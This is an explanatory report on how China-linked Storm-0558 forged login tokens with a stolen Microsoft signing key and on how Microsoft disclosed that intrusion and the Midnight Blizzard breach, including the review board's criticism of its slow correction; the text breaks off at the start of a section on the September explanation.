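# Microsoft's public statements on the Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard intrusions, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism

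## Background: signing keys, state hackers and the ways a company reports a breach

In May and June 2023, a hacking group tied to China read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The email was stored in Microsoft's cloud, and the group got in with one of Microsoft's own signing keys, a secret number that a login system uses to mark a user's pass as genuine. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft reported in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file holding what was in a program's memory when the program failed. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told a government review panel in November but did not tell the public until March 12, 2024, when it added a note to the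 page of the original post.

That panel was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and private experts who examined major cyber incidents. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the board found Microsoft's security culture inadequate for seven reasons, one of which was that Microsoft had left the post uncorrected.

A company can be wrong about a break-in in good faith, particularly in the first weeks, when it is still reading its logs. The six months Microsoft took to correct its account of Storm-0558 are harder to explain. During those months, a second group, run by Russian intelligence, was reading the email of Microsoft executives, and the company again had to decide what to tell people and when.

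### How a cloud login works

Suppose an official named Ana opens her work email in a browser. The mail service sends her browser to a separate identity system, which checks her password and perhaps a code from her phone. If these are correct, the identity system creates a token, a small digital pass. The token contains Ana's identity, the name of the system that issued it, the service it is valid for and its expiry time. The identity system then signs the token, and Ana's browser sends it to the mail service.

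The signature depends on a matched pair of numbers, as Microsoft explains in its guide for developers. The identity system signs with one number, the private key, which it keeps to itself. In accounts of the 2023 theft, "the signing key" always means this private key. The identity system publishes the other number, the public key, which any service can use to check that a signature was made with the private key. The public key cannot be used to make a signature. The mail service checks the signature, checks that the token has not expired and is meant for the mail service, and then opens Ana's mailbox.

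A thief who has the private key does not need Ana's password or phone. The thief can write a token with her name in it, sign it on any computer and present it to the mail service. The signature is valid because the key is real. Microsoft (2023) calls this token forgery. The identity system takes no part in it, so even if Ana changes her password, the thief can still forge another token for her or her minister.

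A stolen token gives an attacker much less access than a stolen signing key. It opens only what its owner could open, and it soon expires. By default, Microsoft gives an ordinary access token a random lifetime of between 60 and 90 minutes. A signing key works for as long as the services accept tokens signed with it, so a cloud provider replaces its keys from time to time and needs to be able to replace one immediately in an emergency. The key used in the Storm-0558 intrusion, the 2016 key, was seven years old and still produced tokens that worked. It should have opened only consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open government and company mailboxes as well.

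A provider can make forgery harder by recording every token it issues and rejecting any token that is missing from the record. The board learned that after intruders broke into Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its identity system to work this way as far as possible. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that it had never issued. The board called signing keys the "crown jewels" of a cloud provider, which seems fair for a system that trusts the signature alone.

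### The two groups

Microsoft names hacking groups after weather. Typhoon stands for China and Blizzard for Russia, while Storm is a provisional name for a group its analysts are still trying to identify. Microsoft has used the name Antique Typhoon for Storm-0558 since August 2024, but the documents of 2023 and early 2024 all use the old name.

Storm-0558 is an espionage group active since about 2000. It has mostly targeted US and European diplomatic, economic and legislative bodies, and people connected with Taiwan or with the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people in western China. In July 2023 Microsoft placed the group in China with only "moderate confidence". Part of its evidence was that the group's core working hours were 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. China time, Monday to Friday. The board, which also heard from the FBI and other agencies, treated the tie to the Chinese state as settled.

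These hackers had long been interested in login systems. Google's threat analysts linked at least one entity connected with Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, a security firm whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The group behind Aurora had tried to learn where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how the companies managed their keys. If Google's link is right, cloud providers had had more than ten years to prepare for a theft like the one in 2023.

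Midnight Blizzard's other names include APT29, Cozy Bear and Nobelium. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners judge that the group is "almost certainly part of the SVR", Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to *SVR Cyber Actors Adapt Tactics for Initial Cloud Access*, an advisory on the website of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand agree. The group is best known for the SolarWinds operation of 2020, in which it tampered with widely used network software to reach the organizations that had installed it. It also uses simpler methods, including password spraying (trying a few likely passwords on many accounts) and looking for dormant accounts that were never closed.

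Such groups target Microsoft because of its customers, who number more than one billion and include the State Department, the Commerce Department and many other parts of the US government. An intruder who gets far enough into a cloud provider gains an advantage in attacking all of its customers. The board concluded that with both the 2016 key and the flaw, Storm-0558 could have opened essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. Midnight Blizzard also had another reason to target Microsoft, which employs analysts who track hackers. According to Microsoft (2024), when the Russian group got into the company's email, it first looked for what the company knew about Midnight Blizzard.

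### The main dates, May 2023 to April 2024

- May 15, 2023: Storm-0558 begins to read customers' email, by the date that Microsoft (2023) gave in its first post on the intrusion. The board heard that the true start may be earlier, since Microsoft's date rested on logs that went back only 30 days.
- June 16: The State Department reports suspicious activity in its mail system to Microsoft.
- June 26: Microsoft discovers that the intruders hold the 2016 key and are signing tokens of their own.
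- July 11: Microsoft makes the intrusion public.
- August 11: The secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, announces that the board will review it.
- September 6: Microsoft publishes the crash dump explanation.
- November: Microsoft tells the board that the explanation was inaccurate. Late in the same month Midnight Blizzard breaks into an old test account at Microsoft, and from there reaches the email of senior executives.
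- January 12, 2024: Microsoft detects Midnight Blizzard. It informs the public and its investors on January 19.
- March 8: Microsoft (2024) reports that the group has used what it found in the stolen email to get into source code and internal systems.
- March 12: Microsoft corrects the September explanation.
- April 2: The Department of Homeland Security publishes the board's report, which bears the date March 20. The day of publication is in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.
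- April 11: CISA (2024) makes public an emergency directive on the email that Midnight Blizzard took.

### Who needs to know, and what

A company that reports a breach is writing for victims, the government, investors and the public, who do not all want the same thing from it.

Victims of a cloud breach often cannot discover it for themselves, because the evidence is in the provider's logs. In the Storm-0558 case, the board noted that only Microsoft could identify most of the people and organizations affected. Victims need to know that they were breached, which accounts the intruder opened, from what date, and what to do about it. Customers who were not affected also want reason to believe that the flaw has been fixed.

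Microsoft and the board disagreed about how much explanation customers are owed. When Microsoft corrected its September post, it stressed that its guidance had not changed and that customers had nothing further to do. If the purpose of a breach report is to tell customers what to do, the mistake about the crash dump was a small one. The board was thinking of customers who are deciding how far to trust Microsoft's cloud, and who may have to answer to their own regulators and clients. Those customers need to know the root cause, the failure that first exposed the key. A company that does not know how a key was stolen cannot be sure it has fixed the weakness. The board's view seems better here, because a customer who believes the cause is known and fixed will judge the risk to be lower than the evidence supports.

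The government is a customer too, but it also has to warn others, trace the intruders and limit the damage to national security. It therefore needs early access to details that would never go into a public post. In an emergency directive of April 2024, CISA called Midnight Blizzard's possession of emails between agencies and Microsoft a "grave and unacceptable risk". It ordered agencies to go through the stolen messages and reset any compromised credentials, which they could do only once they had been told which messages were stolen. The board wanted cloud providers based in the US to report every suspected attack by a foreign state on their own systems to the government, even when no law requires it.

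Investors want to know whether a breach is material, which in securities law means roughly that a reasonable investor would probably consider it when making a decision. On January 19, 2024, Microsoft reported in a Form 8-K, the filing listed companies use to disclose important events, that the Midnight Blizzard intrusion had not had a material impact on its operations so far (Microsoft, 2024). It attached that day's public post as an exhibit, so investors and the public got largely the same text.

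When a foreign intelligence service steals their officials' email, citizens have no direct contact at the company and depend on what it chooses to publish. For the most part, so do journalists and the independent researchers who check the company's claims against the technical evidence. Rival cloud providers also read the company's posts to learn whether the same thing could happen to them.

Some of these needs conflict. An agency hunting an intruder may prefer a good guess within days to a firm finding weeks later. But if a company publishes that guess without labeling it as one, thousands of customers may base their plans on it. The board said providers should be open from the start of an investigation about what they do and do not know.

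### What makes a disclosure good

Companies and their critics both talk about "transparency," but the term is too broad. Microsoft used it to describe its September post, and the board found that Microsoft had not been transparent enough because it left that post uncorrected. It helps to judge speed, accuracy, completeness and the correction of errors separately, because a company can do well on one and badly on another.

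The speed of a disclosure is the time between a company learning something and telling the people who need to know. It has to be measured separately for each audience. The State Department alerted Microsoft to the Storm-0558 intrusion on June 16, 2023. Microsoft began notifying affected organizations around June 19, finished blocking the 2016 key on July 3, and went public 25 days after the State Department's alert. Publishing before the key was blocked might have warned the intruders while they still had a way in. Microsoft disclosed the Midnight Blizzard intrusion to the public seven days after detecting it.

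A statement is accurate if it fits the evidence the company holds on the day it speaks. A guess that a company presents as a finding is inaccurate even if it later turns out to be true. The September post was mixed by this standard. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft itself and called the crash dump the most probable route, but it presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding of its investigation.

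A disclosure can be accurate and still omit the fact that matters most to the reader, so its completeness should be judged separately, against what the company knew when it published. In January 2024 Microsoft wrote that there was no evidence "to date" that Midnight Blizzard had accessed source code, and in March it reported that the group had. The later report alone does not show that Microsoft withheld anything in January, since that depends on what its investigators had seen by then.

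The main question about the September post is how long Microsoft took to correct it after learning of the error. The post stood uncorrected for 188 days. Microsoft has not said exactly when it discovered the error, only that it was soon after publication, but it knew by its November meeting with the board, about four months before the correction. Correction also affects the value of reporting quickly. Readers can forgive mistakes in an early report if they have reason to expect the company to fix them. Otherwise, they would do better to wait or to discount what they read.

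## How Storm-0558 read government email in 2023, and who noticed

Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, more than two years before Storm-0558 used it to read government email. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it postponed the retirement because work to harden its consumer key systems ran into unforeseen difficulties. In 2021 it also stopped replacing consumer keys altogether.

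### A key kept past its retirement date

Microsoft runs two identity systems, each with its own signing keys. The older one, designed more than 20 years ago, serves consumer accounts. The newer one, Entra (formerly Azure Active Directory), serves companies and governments. Staff originally replaced, or rotated, the consumer keys by hand. Microsoft later automated rotation in the newer system and meant to bring the same technology to the consumer system, but had not done so by the time of the intrusion. Staff continued to rotate consumer keys by hand, though infrequently, until a major cloud outage in 2021. Microsoft traced the outage to the manual process and stopped rotating the keys by hand.

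Rotation does carry a risk, because users cannot log in if a provider removes a key that its services still rely on. Microsoft's *Notification* to customers about an outage in March 2021 describes an accident of this kind, in which a bug caused an automated system to remove a key that Microsoft had marked to be kept longer than usual. The board does not name the outage that ended manual rotation, but it was probably not this one, which involved enterprise keys and an automated process. Still, the March outage shows why a company might pause rotation for a while. It is harder to see why the pause lasted two years. Microsoft had no automated alert for old keys in the consumer system, so the responsible teams got no reminder that the 2016 key was still there.

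By 2023 Microsoft's own systems were no longer supposed to sign new tokens with the key, and in July of that year Microsoft called it "inactive". That was true only of signing, because Microsoft's services still accepted tokens signed with it.

### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

An old consumer key should not have given access to State Department email. Microsoft explained why it did in a September 2023 post, and did not change that explanation when it corrected the post in March 2024.

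The problem began in September 2018, when Microsoft introduced a shared endpoint, a web address from which an application could fetch the public keys of both its personal and work identity systems. Many customers had wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account. For every token, an application using the endpoint had to confirm that one of the listed keys had signed it and that the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft's documentation described the second check, but the software library it gave developers for validating tokens made only the first.

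In 2022 Microsoft moved its mail systems to the shared endpoint. The mail developers assumed the library made both checks, so they did not add the missing one. From then on, a token signed with the 2016 key could open an official's work mailbox.

Microsoft suspects that the group already had the key in 2021, before this gap existed. The company told the board that it did not know when the intruders discovered the gap, and guessed that they had found it by trial and error.

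A second design flaw made it easier for the intruders to keep their access. Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's work email, had a function that issued tokens for reading a mailbox. After logging in with a forged token, the intruders requested a mailbox token from this function. They could then use that token to get a new one from the same function, according to Microsoft. They used scripts to download messages and attachments and to list folders. The group sent its traffic through proxy servers, which hid where it came from. Some of its servers were near the victims, probably so that the connections would look ordinary.

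### Whose email the group read

The board counted 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts as victims, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft had first publicly estimated about 25 organizations. Besides the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives, the victims included three think tanks, four foreign government bodies, four educational institutions and three private organizations.

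Raimondo and Burns were the most prominent officials whose email the group read. It also got into the email of Daniel Kritenbrink, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia and the Pacific, and Don Bacon, a congressman on the Armed Services Committee and in the House Taiwan Caucus. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, while Secretary of State Antony Blinken was preparing to visit Beijing. Some of the compromised State Department accounts belonged to people working on the trip.

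The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Department officials told Senate staff that these came from 10 accounts, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers steal US State Dept emails in Microsoft breach* (2023). Nine of the account holders worked on East Asia and the Pacific, and one worked on Europe. The board's figures add up to 13 accounts: six that the department had identified by June 19, six more identified in the following days and one found later. Neither source explains the difference. The hackers also obtained a list of every email address in the department, according to a Senate staffer cited in ABC 17 News' *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 emails from senior State Department officials in May*. Such a list would help anyone planning another attempt.

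The intruders got into far fewer organizations, 22, than the key could have opened. Microsoft thinks the group held back on purpose, weighing what it could learn from each mailbox against the risk of being noticed. The key could also have worked on other Microsoft cloud applications and on some outside applications that relied on Microsoft's login. Microsoft told the board it was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the intruders had used the key only on email.

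### The State Department's alarm

A forged token doesn't produce failed password attempts or strange login codes that defenders could notice. In this case, the intruder's software read the mail in an unusual way.

Microsoft's MailItemsAccessed log records access to mailboxes and identifies the application involved. Analysts at the State Department's security operations center had used it to list the applications that normally accessed the department's mailboxes. Drawing on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access, they then wrote rules that raised an alert when the pattern changed. They named one rule "Big Yellow Taxi".

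On June 15, 2023, the center noticed anomalies in access to the mail system. The next day, a rule called Big Yellow Taxi produced several alerts. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal. The team rated the event moderate but still investigated, and called Microsoft that day, a Friday at the start of a holiday weekend. CISA already had people at the department on a routine search for intruders, and they began collecting data. By June 21, the government had used a legal order to get a copy of the disk from a server that the hackers had rented from a US company.

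CISA and the FBI, in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), credited the discovery to the MailItemsAccessed log and to the record of normal activity that the analysts had built from it. CISA later imitated the intruders' method as closely as it could without the key and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in the log, so any victim that had it had at least a chance of catching them.

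Microsoft included the log only in its premium auditing service, which the State Department received because it had bought G5, an expensive license for government agencies. The board heard that few of the other victims, if any, had a similar license. The license alone would not have been enough, because the log is enormous. Few organizations studied it closely, and a small one would struggle to. Microsoft learned of the theft of one of its most important secrets because the State Department had paid extra for the license and then put in years of work.

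### Why the Commerce Department could not look back

Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that the department was also a victim. Microsoft initially reported that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but logs it supplied later showed that they already had access on June 6.

Commerce wanted to make its own assessment, including of the bureaus under it, but it had no premium license. Microsoft switched on the extra logging but had no earlier entries to share, because it had never collected them for customers on the cheaper license. Microsoft had other records that its own teams used to track hackers, and it gave Commerce parts of the logs for the affected accounts and a list of internet addresses to search for. Commerce collected the affected users' devices and suspended their mailboxes, but it still could not complete its assessment. British victims also lacked the premium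 logs, and the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

These customers therefore had to rely on Microsoft for the history of their mailboxes, and when the first date Microsoft gave was wrong, they had no records to correct it with.

In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked in 2021. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), pointed out that few customers had logs going back that far. Those with the standard E3 license could see back only to June 2023, and those with the premium E5 license only to September 2022.

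Microsoft changed its logging policy on July 19, 2023, eight days after it disclosed the intrusion. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It would also keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said that CISA and Microsoft had been working on this for over a year. The plan therefore predated the intrusion, though the timing suggests that the intrusion sped it up.

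The announcement said that the changes would begin in September 2023. Microsoft said the longer retention started to reach customers in October, but the log that State had used to find Storm-0558 took longer. Practical 365, in *Microsoft’s Glacial Progress to Improve Purview Audit* (2023), objected that standard customers would not get it until June 2024. Federal civilian agencies came first, and in February 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that all of them would have the expanded logs regardless of license. For standard customers in general, Microsoft scheduled a preview from March 2024 and the full release from late June to mid-September. On that schedule, some customers would get the log State had used about 14 months after Microsoft's announcement.

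### Microsoft's search for the explanation

After the State Department called on June 16, Microsoft's responders soon recognized Storm-0558 from its servers and methods. They reasonably assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens, as it had before, most likely with malware on the victims' devices. Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected iPhones and iPads in particular. It spent the first two days of its investigation gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, but this did not help.

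Microsoft's analysts then compared the credentials that the intruders had used in the mail service with the identity system's records. According to Microsoft, they could not find the tokens from which those credentials should have come, which suggested that someone outside the company was making tokens. The analysts first suspected a stolen enterprise key, but on June 26 they found that the signatures came from the 2016 consumer key. Microsoft now knew that an outsider was opening enterprise mail with a consumer key that its own systems should no longer have been using to sign.

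Staff worked through the night. On June 27 Microsoft rated the incident SEV-0, its highest level of urgency, which requires coordination across the company, including with senior leaders and the board of directors.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including that an insider took it while Microsoft was creating it and that the hackers had a quantum computer able to break the mathematics behind the signatures. It assigned teams to each hypothesis and asked them to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now detect it. The list was thorough, but it was also long partly because the company had kept so little evidence. Nine months later, Microsoft had found no evidence of a break-in at the signing system or a malicious insider, and it still could not tell the board how the key was stolen.

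The accounts also disagree about when Microsoft shut the key off. The board's timeline says that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, two days before it discovered that the intruders were using it, and The Record repeated that date. The board cites Microsoft's post of July 14, along with an unnamed source. The post, however, gives four different dates:

- June 26: Outlook Web Access stops renewing tokens through the flawed function.
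- June 27: Outlook Web Access stops accepting tokens signed with the 2016 key.
- June 29: Microsoft finishes replacing the key.
- July 3: Microsoft blocks the key for all affected consumer accounts.

June 27 is the better date for the end of access to government email. Microsoft could hardly have revoked the key as stolen on June 24, before it knew about the theft. According to the board's own overview, Microsoft had also cleared stored credentials by June 27, and the group went back to phishing (sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access) almost immediately afterward. Microsoft may have taken some earlier step on June 24 that it has not described, since the board dates the last group of State Department break-ins it reports to between June 21 and June 24.

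After Microsoft revoked the 2016 key, it could use the key to find the intruders. Its identity system no longer signed anything with that key, so any new token bearing the key's signature had to be hostile. Investigators did not have to separate the thief's logins from the owner's, as they do with an ordinary stolen credential. The group kept trying to make new tokens after the key stopped working, and each failed attempt gave Microsoft more information about the group.

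Analysts applied the same reasoning to older logs. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so they could identify the intruders' requests by searching for that mismatch. Microsoft believes this gave it the exact number of people the group had targeted, but the search could go back only as far as the logs it still had. Microsoft also obtained the malware that the group used to sign tokens.

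### The engineer from Affirmed Networks

Microsoft's search for how the theft happened led back to an intrusion two years earlier. In April 2020 Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G and other advanced networking. Microsoft believes that before the purchase Storm-0558 had broken into the device of an Affirmed engineer whose expertise interested the group. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on the compromised device. The hackers captured a token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer. TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson attributed the break-in to token-stealing malware (an MSA is a consumer Microsoft account).

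The group had access between April and August 2021. It went through documents on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and Microsoft concluded that the group was looking for information about identity systems and running the company's cloud. Microsoft also believes the group obtained sensitive login and identity data. Microsoft's crash dump explanation of September 2023 involved an engineer's account compromised in this intrusion.

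The case for a link with the stolen key is circumstantial. The same group was inside Microsoft's network in 2021, looking for the kind of secret it had in 2023. Microsoft told the board that it thinks the two intrusions are probably connected because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 got into its network. Microsoft's poor record of detecting the group weakens that argument. The company connected the engineer's device to its network without noticing that hackers controlled it, and in 2023 it learned of the forged tokens from a customer.

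Microsoft has no direct evidence that Storm-0558 took the key in 2021, and no logs showing that the key left by any other route. When the board finished its review, it was still unknown whether the group had taken other keys.

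## What Microsoft told victims, agencies and the public in summer 2023

Microsoft disclosed the Storm-0558 intrusion on July 11, 2023, two weeks after learning that the group was forging tokens with a Microsoft signing key. It published two posts that day, one for security staff and a shorter one for general readers, and added a long technical analysis on July 14. Outsiders had little other information about the intrusion until September.

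### The posts of July 11 and July 14

Microsoft told security staff that a group based in China had used forged tokens to read email at about 25 organizations, beginning on May 15. It wrote that it had stopped the attack, that customers did not need to do anything, and that, according to its investigations, it had already contacted everyone affected. Microsoft named no victims and said the group mainly targeted government agencies in Western Europe. A senior Homeland Security official said that nine of the organizations were in the United States, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Chinese hackers breach US government email through Microsoft cloud* (2023).

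Microsoft's count of organizations was fairly close to the Cyber Safety Review Board's later figure of 22, but its description of the personal accounts understated their number. In *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, its post for general readers, Microsoft wrote of "a small number" of related consumer accounts, while the board later counted 503. Microsoft had given the FBI a list of affected accounts the day before it published the post, so it had at least a partial count. The board does not report how many accounts were on that list, and Microsoft may have found more later.

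Microsoft gave May 15 as the start date without qualification, despite the 30-day limit on its logs. That date is 32 days before the State Department's call, about as far back as such logs would have reached. Microsoft's July 14 analysis partly supports the date, because a server the group used specifically to replay tokens first appeared on May 15. But the analysis also lists proxy servers from the campaign, the earliest of which Microsoft had seen on March 9. A proxy only hides where traffic comes from, so the March date doesn't prove that the group was already reading email. Microsoft's statement would have fitted the evidence better if it had said "no later than May 15".

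Microsoft worded all three posts carefully and never called the intrusion a breach. On July 11 it called the flaw that let a consumer key open work mailboxes a "token validation issue". By July 14 it was calling the flaw a "validation error in Microsoft code", and it also admitted a "design flaw" in the function that renewed the intruders' tokens. It used the word "vulnerabilities" only for weaknesses the group had exploited in earlier attacks. Others were blunter, including Ducklin, who called the case "a tale of two semi-zero days" in *Microsoft hit by Storm season*, written for the security company Sophos. In the industry, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker can fix it.

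The choice of word has some practical importance because software companies normally list vulnerabilities in a public catalog. Cloud providers, however, often leave out those that customers don't have to patch themselves. The board thought these omissions made it hard for customers to understand the risks of relying on a provider.

Microsoft also wrote that the group had "acquired" the key. It used "stealing" on July 14, but for its abandoned theory that the hackers had taken tokens from customers' devices. The Stack reported that Microsoft refused to answer questions about how the group got the key. "Acquired" is defensible because Microsoft did not know whether the group had broken in, had help from an insider or used some other method, and the word covers all of these. But Microsoft could have written that it did not know. It came close only on July 14, when it called the matter one of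 "ongoing investigation".

That admission came well down in the analysis. In the summary at the top, Microsoft wrote that it had "identified the root cause". It presumably meant the forged tokens and the faulty check, since it had not found the failure that let the group obtain the key. It also wrote that its improvements since 2016 would disrupt the ways it believed the group could have obtained a key. This could give customers only limited reassurance while Microsoft was still trying to find out how the group had actually done so.

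The July 14 analysis was still much more useful than the earlier posts. In it, Microsoft explained how its investigators had started from a wrong theory, listed the servers the group had used, and published the key's thumbprint, a short code that identifies it. Outsiders could use the thumbprint to investigate the key.

### Wiz and the reach of the key

On July 11 Microsoft wrote that it had seen the forged tokens only in its two browser mail services, Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. On July 14 it added that "no other environment was impacted". A week later, researchers at the cloud security vendor Wiz argued that the key used to forge the tokens could have given access to far more than email.

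Applications that accept Microsoft logins download a list of the public keys they should trust, and Microsoft publishes different lists for different kinds of application. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* compares the current lists with old copies in the Internet Archive and identifies a key, present since at least 2016, that Microsoft replaced between June 27 and July 5, 2023. The key's thumbprint matched the one Microsoft had published. Its certificate had expired in April 2021, but the key was still on the lists in June 2023, so applications using those lists would have accepted tokens signed with it.

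How much a forger could do depended on the application:

- If it accepted only personal accounts, the forger could log in as any of its users. This group included personal versions of OneDrive and Teams, as well as outside sites with a "Login with Microsoft" button.
- If it accepted both personal and work accounts, the forger could pose as any personal user. The forger could also pose as a work user if the developers had left out the same check that Microsoft's mail developers had.
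- If it accepted work accounts from many organizations, it was at risk only if its developers had pointed it to the wrong list.
- If it served a single organization, the key did not work.

Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable. Most of their owners could not check whether anyone had used the key against them, because forged tokens leave no issuance record at Microsoft and few applications record which key signed the tokens they accept. Revoking the key did not remove all the risk. An intruder who had already got into an application could have left another way in, and some applications might have stored an old copy of the list of trusted keys and continued to accept the revoked one.

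Wiz therefore urged customers to update Microsoft's software library and refresh their lists. Microsoft had released the update on July 12 but told customers that there was no immediate risk and that they could install it at their next scheduled maintenance. Its assurance that customers did not need to act was sound for Microsoft's own mail services but too broad for applications that customers had built themselves.

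A Microsoft spokesperson told reporters that many of Wiz's claims were "speculative and not evidence-based", according to The Record's *Microsoft disputes report on Chinese hacking*. In a statement quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*, the company said that Wiz had described "hypothetical attack scenarios" and that Microsoft had "not observed those outcomes in the wild". But Microsoft engineers had vetted the Wiz report, as CyberScoop pointed out, and Wiz had thanked them in it for helping to make sure it was accurate.

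Wiz based its case on Microsoft's published key lists and documentation, which anyone could check, though it had a commercial reason to make the danger sound large, and its post ended with an invitation to book a product demonstration. Wiz had also written only that the group "could have" forged these tokens, not that it had. Microsoft's reply was about what the hackers had done, so it didn't answer Wiz's main argument. The reply was also less reassuring than it sounded, because Microsoft could observe an attack only where someone had kept suitable logs. In its September *Storm-0558 Update*, Wiz asked whether Microsoft had logs that were detailed enough and went back far enough to rule out other uses of the key.

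The board interviewed both companies. It agreed with Wiz about what the key could do and reported no evidence against Microsoft's view that the group had used it only on email. Some customers would have wanted to know in July what the key could access, because they had to decide whether to search their own applications.

CISA had similar complaints. In their July 12 advisory, CISA and the FBI relied on Microsoft's post to describe how the company had dealt with the key, and they also used the word "acquired". CISA later reviewed Microsoft's public statements in depth and told the board that the statements needed to be clearer about how far the damage could have spread. It found gaps in Microsoft's disclosures about what else the key could do, how the company had responded, and whether the intruders could have reached internal servers or more keys. The board's report is the only public account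 of this critique. CISA had a seat on the board, so the two bodies are not fully independent of each other, but Wiz had used public documents to reach much the same view of what the key could do.

### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft began notifying individuals around July 4, about two weeks after it notified the first organizations. It used text messages, emails to recovery addresses, pop-ups in its authenticator app and special notices for people targeted by foreign states. Some victims never saw these messages, and others told the FBI they had mistaken them for spam and ignored them.

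The FBI first planned to focus on officials with the most sensitive information. When it learned that some victims did not know anyone had read their email, it decided to notify every account owner it could identify, with help from its field offices and other agencies. By July 25 it had identified nearly all the owners.

The law also limited what Microsoft could tell the government without a victim's consent. When the hackers had broken into an official's personal account, the company could not at first give the official's name to their agency, and it suggested that the government get a warrant. The restriction protected customers' privacy but delayed the agencies that were trying to help their own staff.

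In Britain, Microsoft sent notices to 63 prominent people between July 4 and July 14. The National Cyber Security Centre worried that some recipients would ignore the notices, even though the intrusion was widely reported. The agency briefed the most sensitive victims personally and asked them what the hackers might have taken. Identifying the victims took the agency considerable time and effort.

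In mid-July, Nebraska congressman Don Bacon got an email from Microsoft asking him to change his password. He thought it looked strange and possibly fraudulent, so he changed the password by going to his account directly instead of using the link. He still did not know that spies had been reading his email. Bacon is a retired Air Force brigadier general with training in electronic warfare, and his spokesperson said that he always assumes someone is monitoring his email, according to Lyngaas in *Republican lawmaker says Chinese hackers breached his emails*.

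The FBI told him about the breach on August 14. In a post that day, quoted in The Record's *China email hacks included accounts of House member*, he wrote that the hackers had been in his personal and campaign email from May 15 to June 16. He blamed a "vulnerability in the Microsoft software" and stressed that it was not "user error", a plainer explanation than Microsoft had given in its own posts.

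The advice in the email was of little use, since a new password does not stop a forged token and Microsoft had already blocked the key. Microsoft needed to tell Bacon that the group had read his messages, so that he could work out what it had learned and warn the people he had written to. Microsoft did send him a fuller explanation, but it may well have come after the FBI's call, since the board says it linked the intrusion to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to China at the end of August.

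*Chinese Spies Who Read State Dept. Email Also Hacked GOP Congressman* (The Washington Post, 2023) took Bacon's late notification as a sign that investigators were still discovering victims. The board's account suggests that Microsoft had identified him about a month earlier and that its warning had failed. Microsoft's July 14 statement that it had "notified every impacted customer" may have been correct if it meant only that the company had sent the messages.

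### What Microsoft shared with governments

Agencies also depended on what Microsoft chose to share, and their experiences differed. The FBI told the board that Microsoft's help was critically important in understanding the intrusion and tracing it to Storm-0558. CISA had a harder time because Microsoft delayed contacting the agency and was reluctant to share data until the company was more certain of the facts.

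CISA tried to imitate the attack in a test account and contacted Microsoft about it. Microsoft confirmed that it had noticed the attempt, and only then gave CISA detailed briefings and limited access to its evidence about the group's servers. The board does not say how many days this took.

The Commerce Department complained to the board that Microsoft had publicly named it as a victim in the July 11 announcement without warning it first. But neither of the July 11 posts on Microsoft's website names Commerce, and the revision history of the post for security staff does not mention removing a name. The board does not quote the passage it had in mind. The department confirmed on July 12 that Microsoft had told it about the compromise, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Hackers Compromised Emails Of US Commerce Secretary*, but this does not show that Microsoft had warned it about the announcement.

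Microsoft had reason to fear speaking too soon, because its mistaken early advice had already led British investigators to waste two days collecting victims' phones and tablets. The board does not say how confidently Microsoft presented its theory to them. If Microsoft called it a guess, sharing it was reasonable despite the lost time, because the British could test it. The British also found it useful to compare notes with CISA in the first week, when neither agency had the full story.

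Silence also does harm, though the harm is harder to measure. CISA had to warn other agencies and could have used Microsoft's early findings, even if some later proved wrong. It might then have had less to work out for itself. Microsoft had good reason to stay quiet in public until it had blocked the key, because an announcement could have alerted the hackers, but that risk didn't justify making CISA wait.

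Fear of error also does little to excuse the gaps in the July posts. Microsoft could have written on July 11 that it did not know how the group had obtained the key, and that its logs might not show when the intrusion began. Both statements would have been true regardless of what it learned later.

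## The September 2023 explanation and its correction six months later

On September 6, 2023, eight weeks after it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft published an explanation of how Storm-0558 got the 2016 key, a question it had left open in July. It wrote that its technical investigation "has concluded" and described a chain of accidents that began with a computer crash in April 2021, but it had no direct evidence for the central part of that chain.

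### The route Microsoft described

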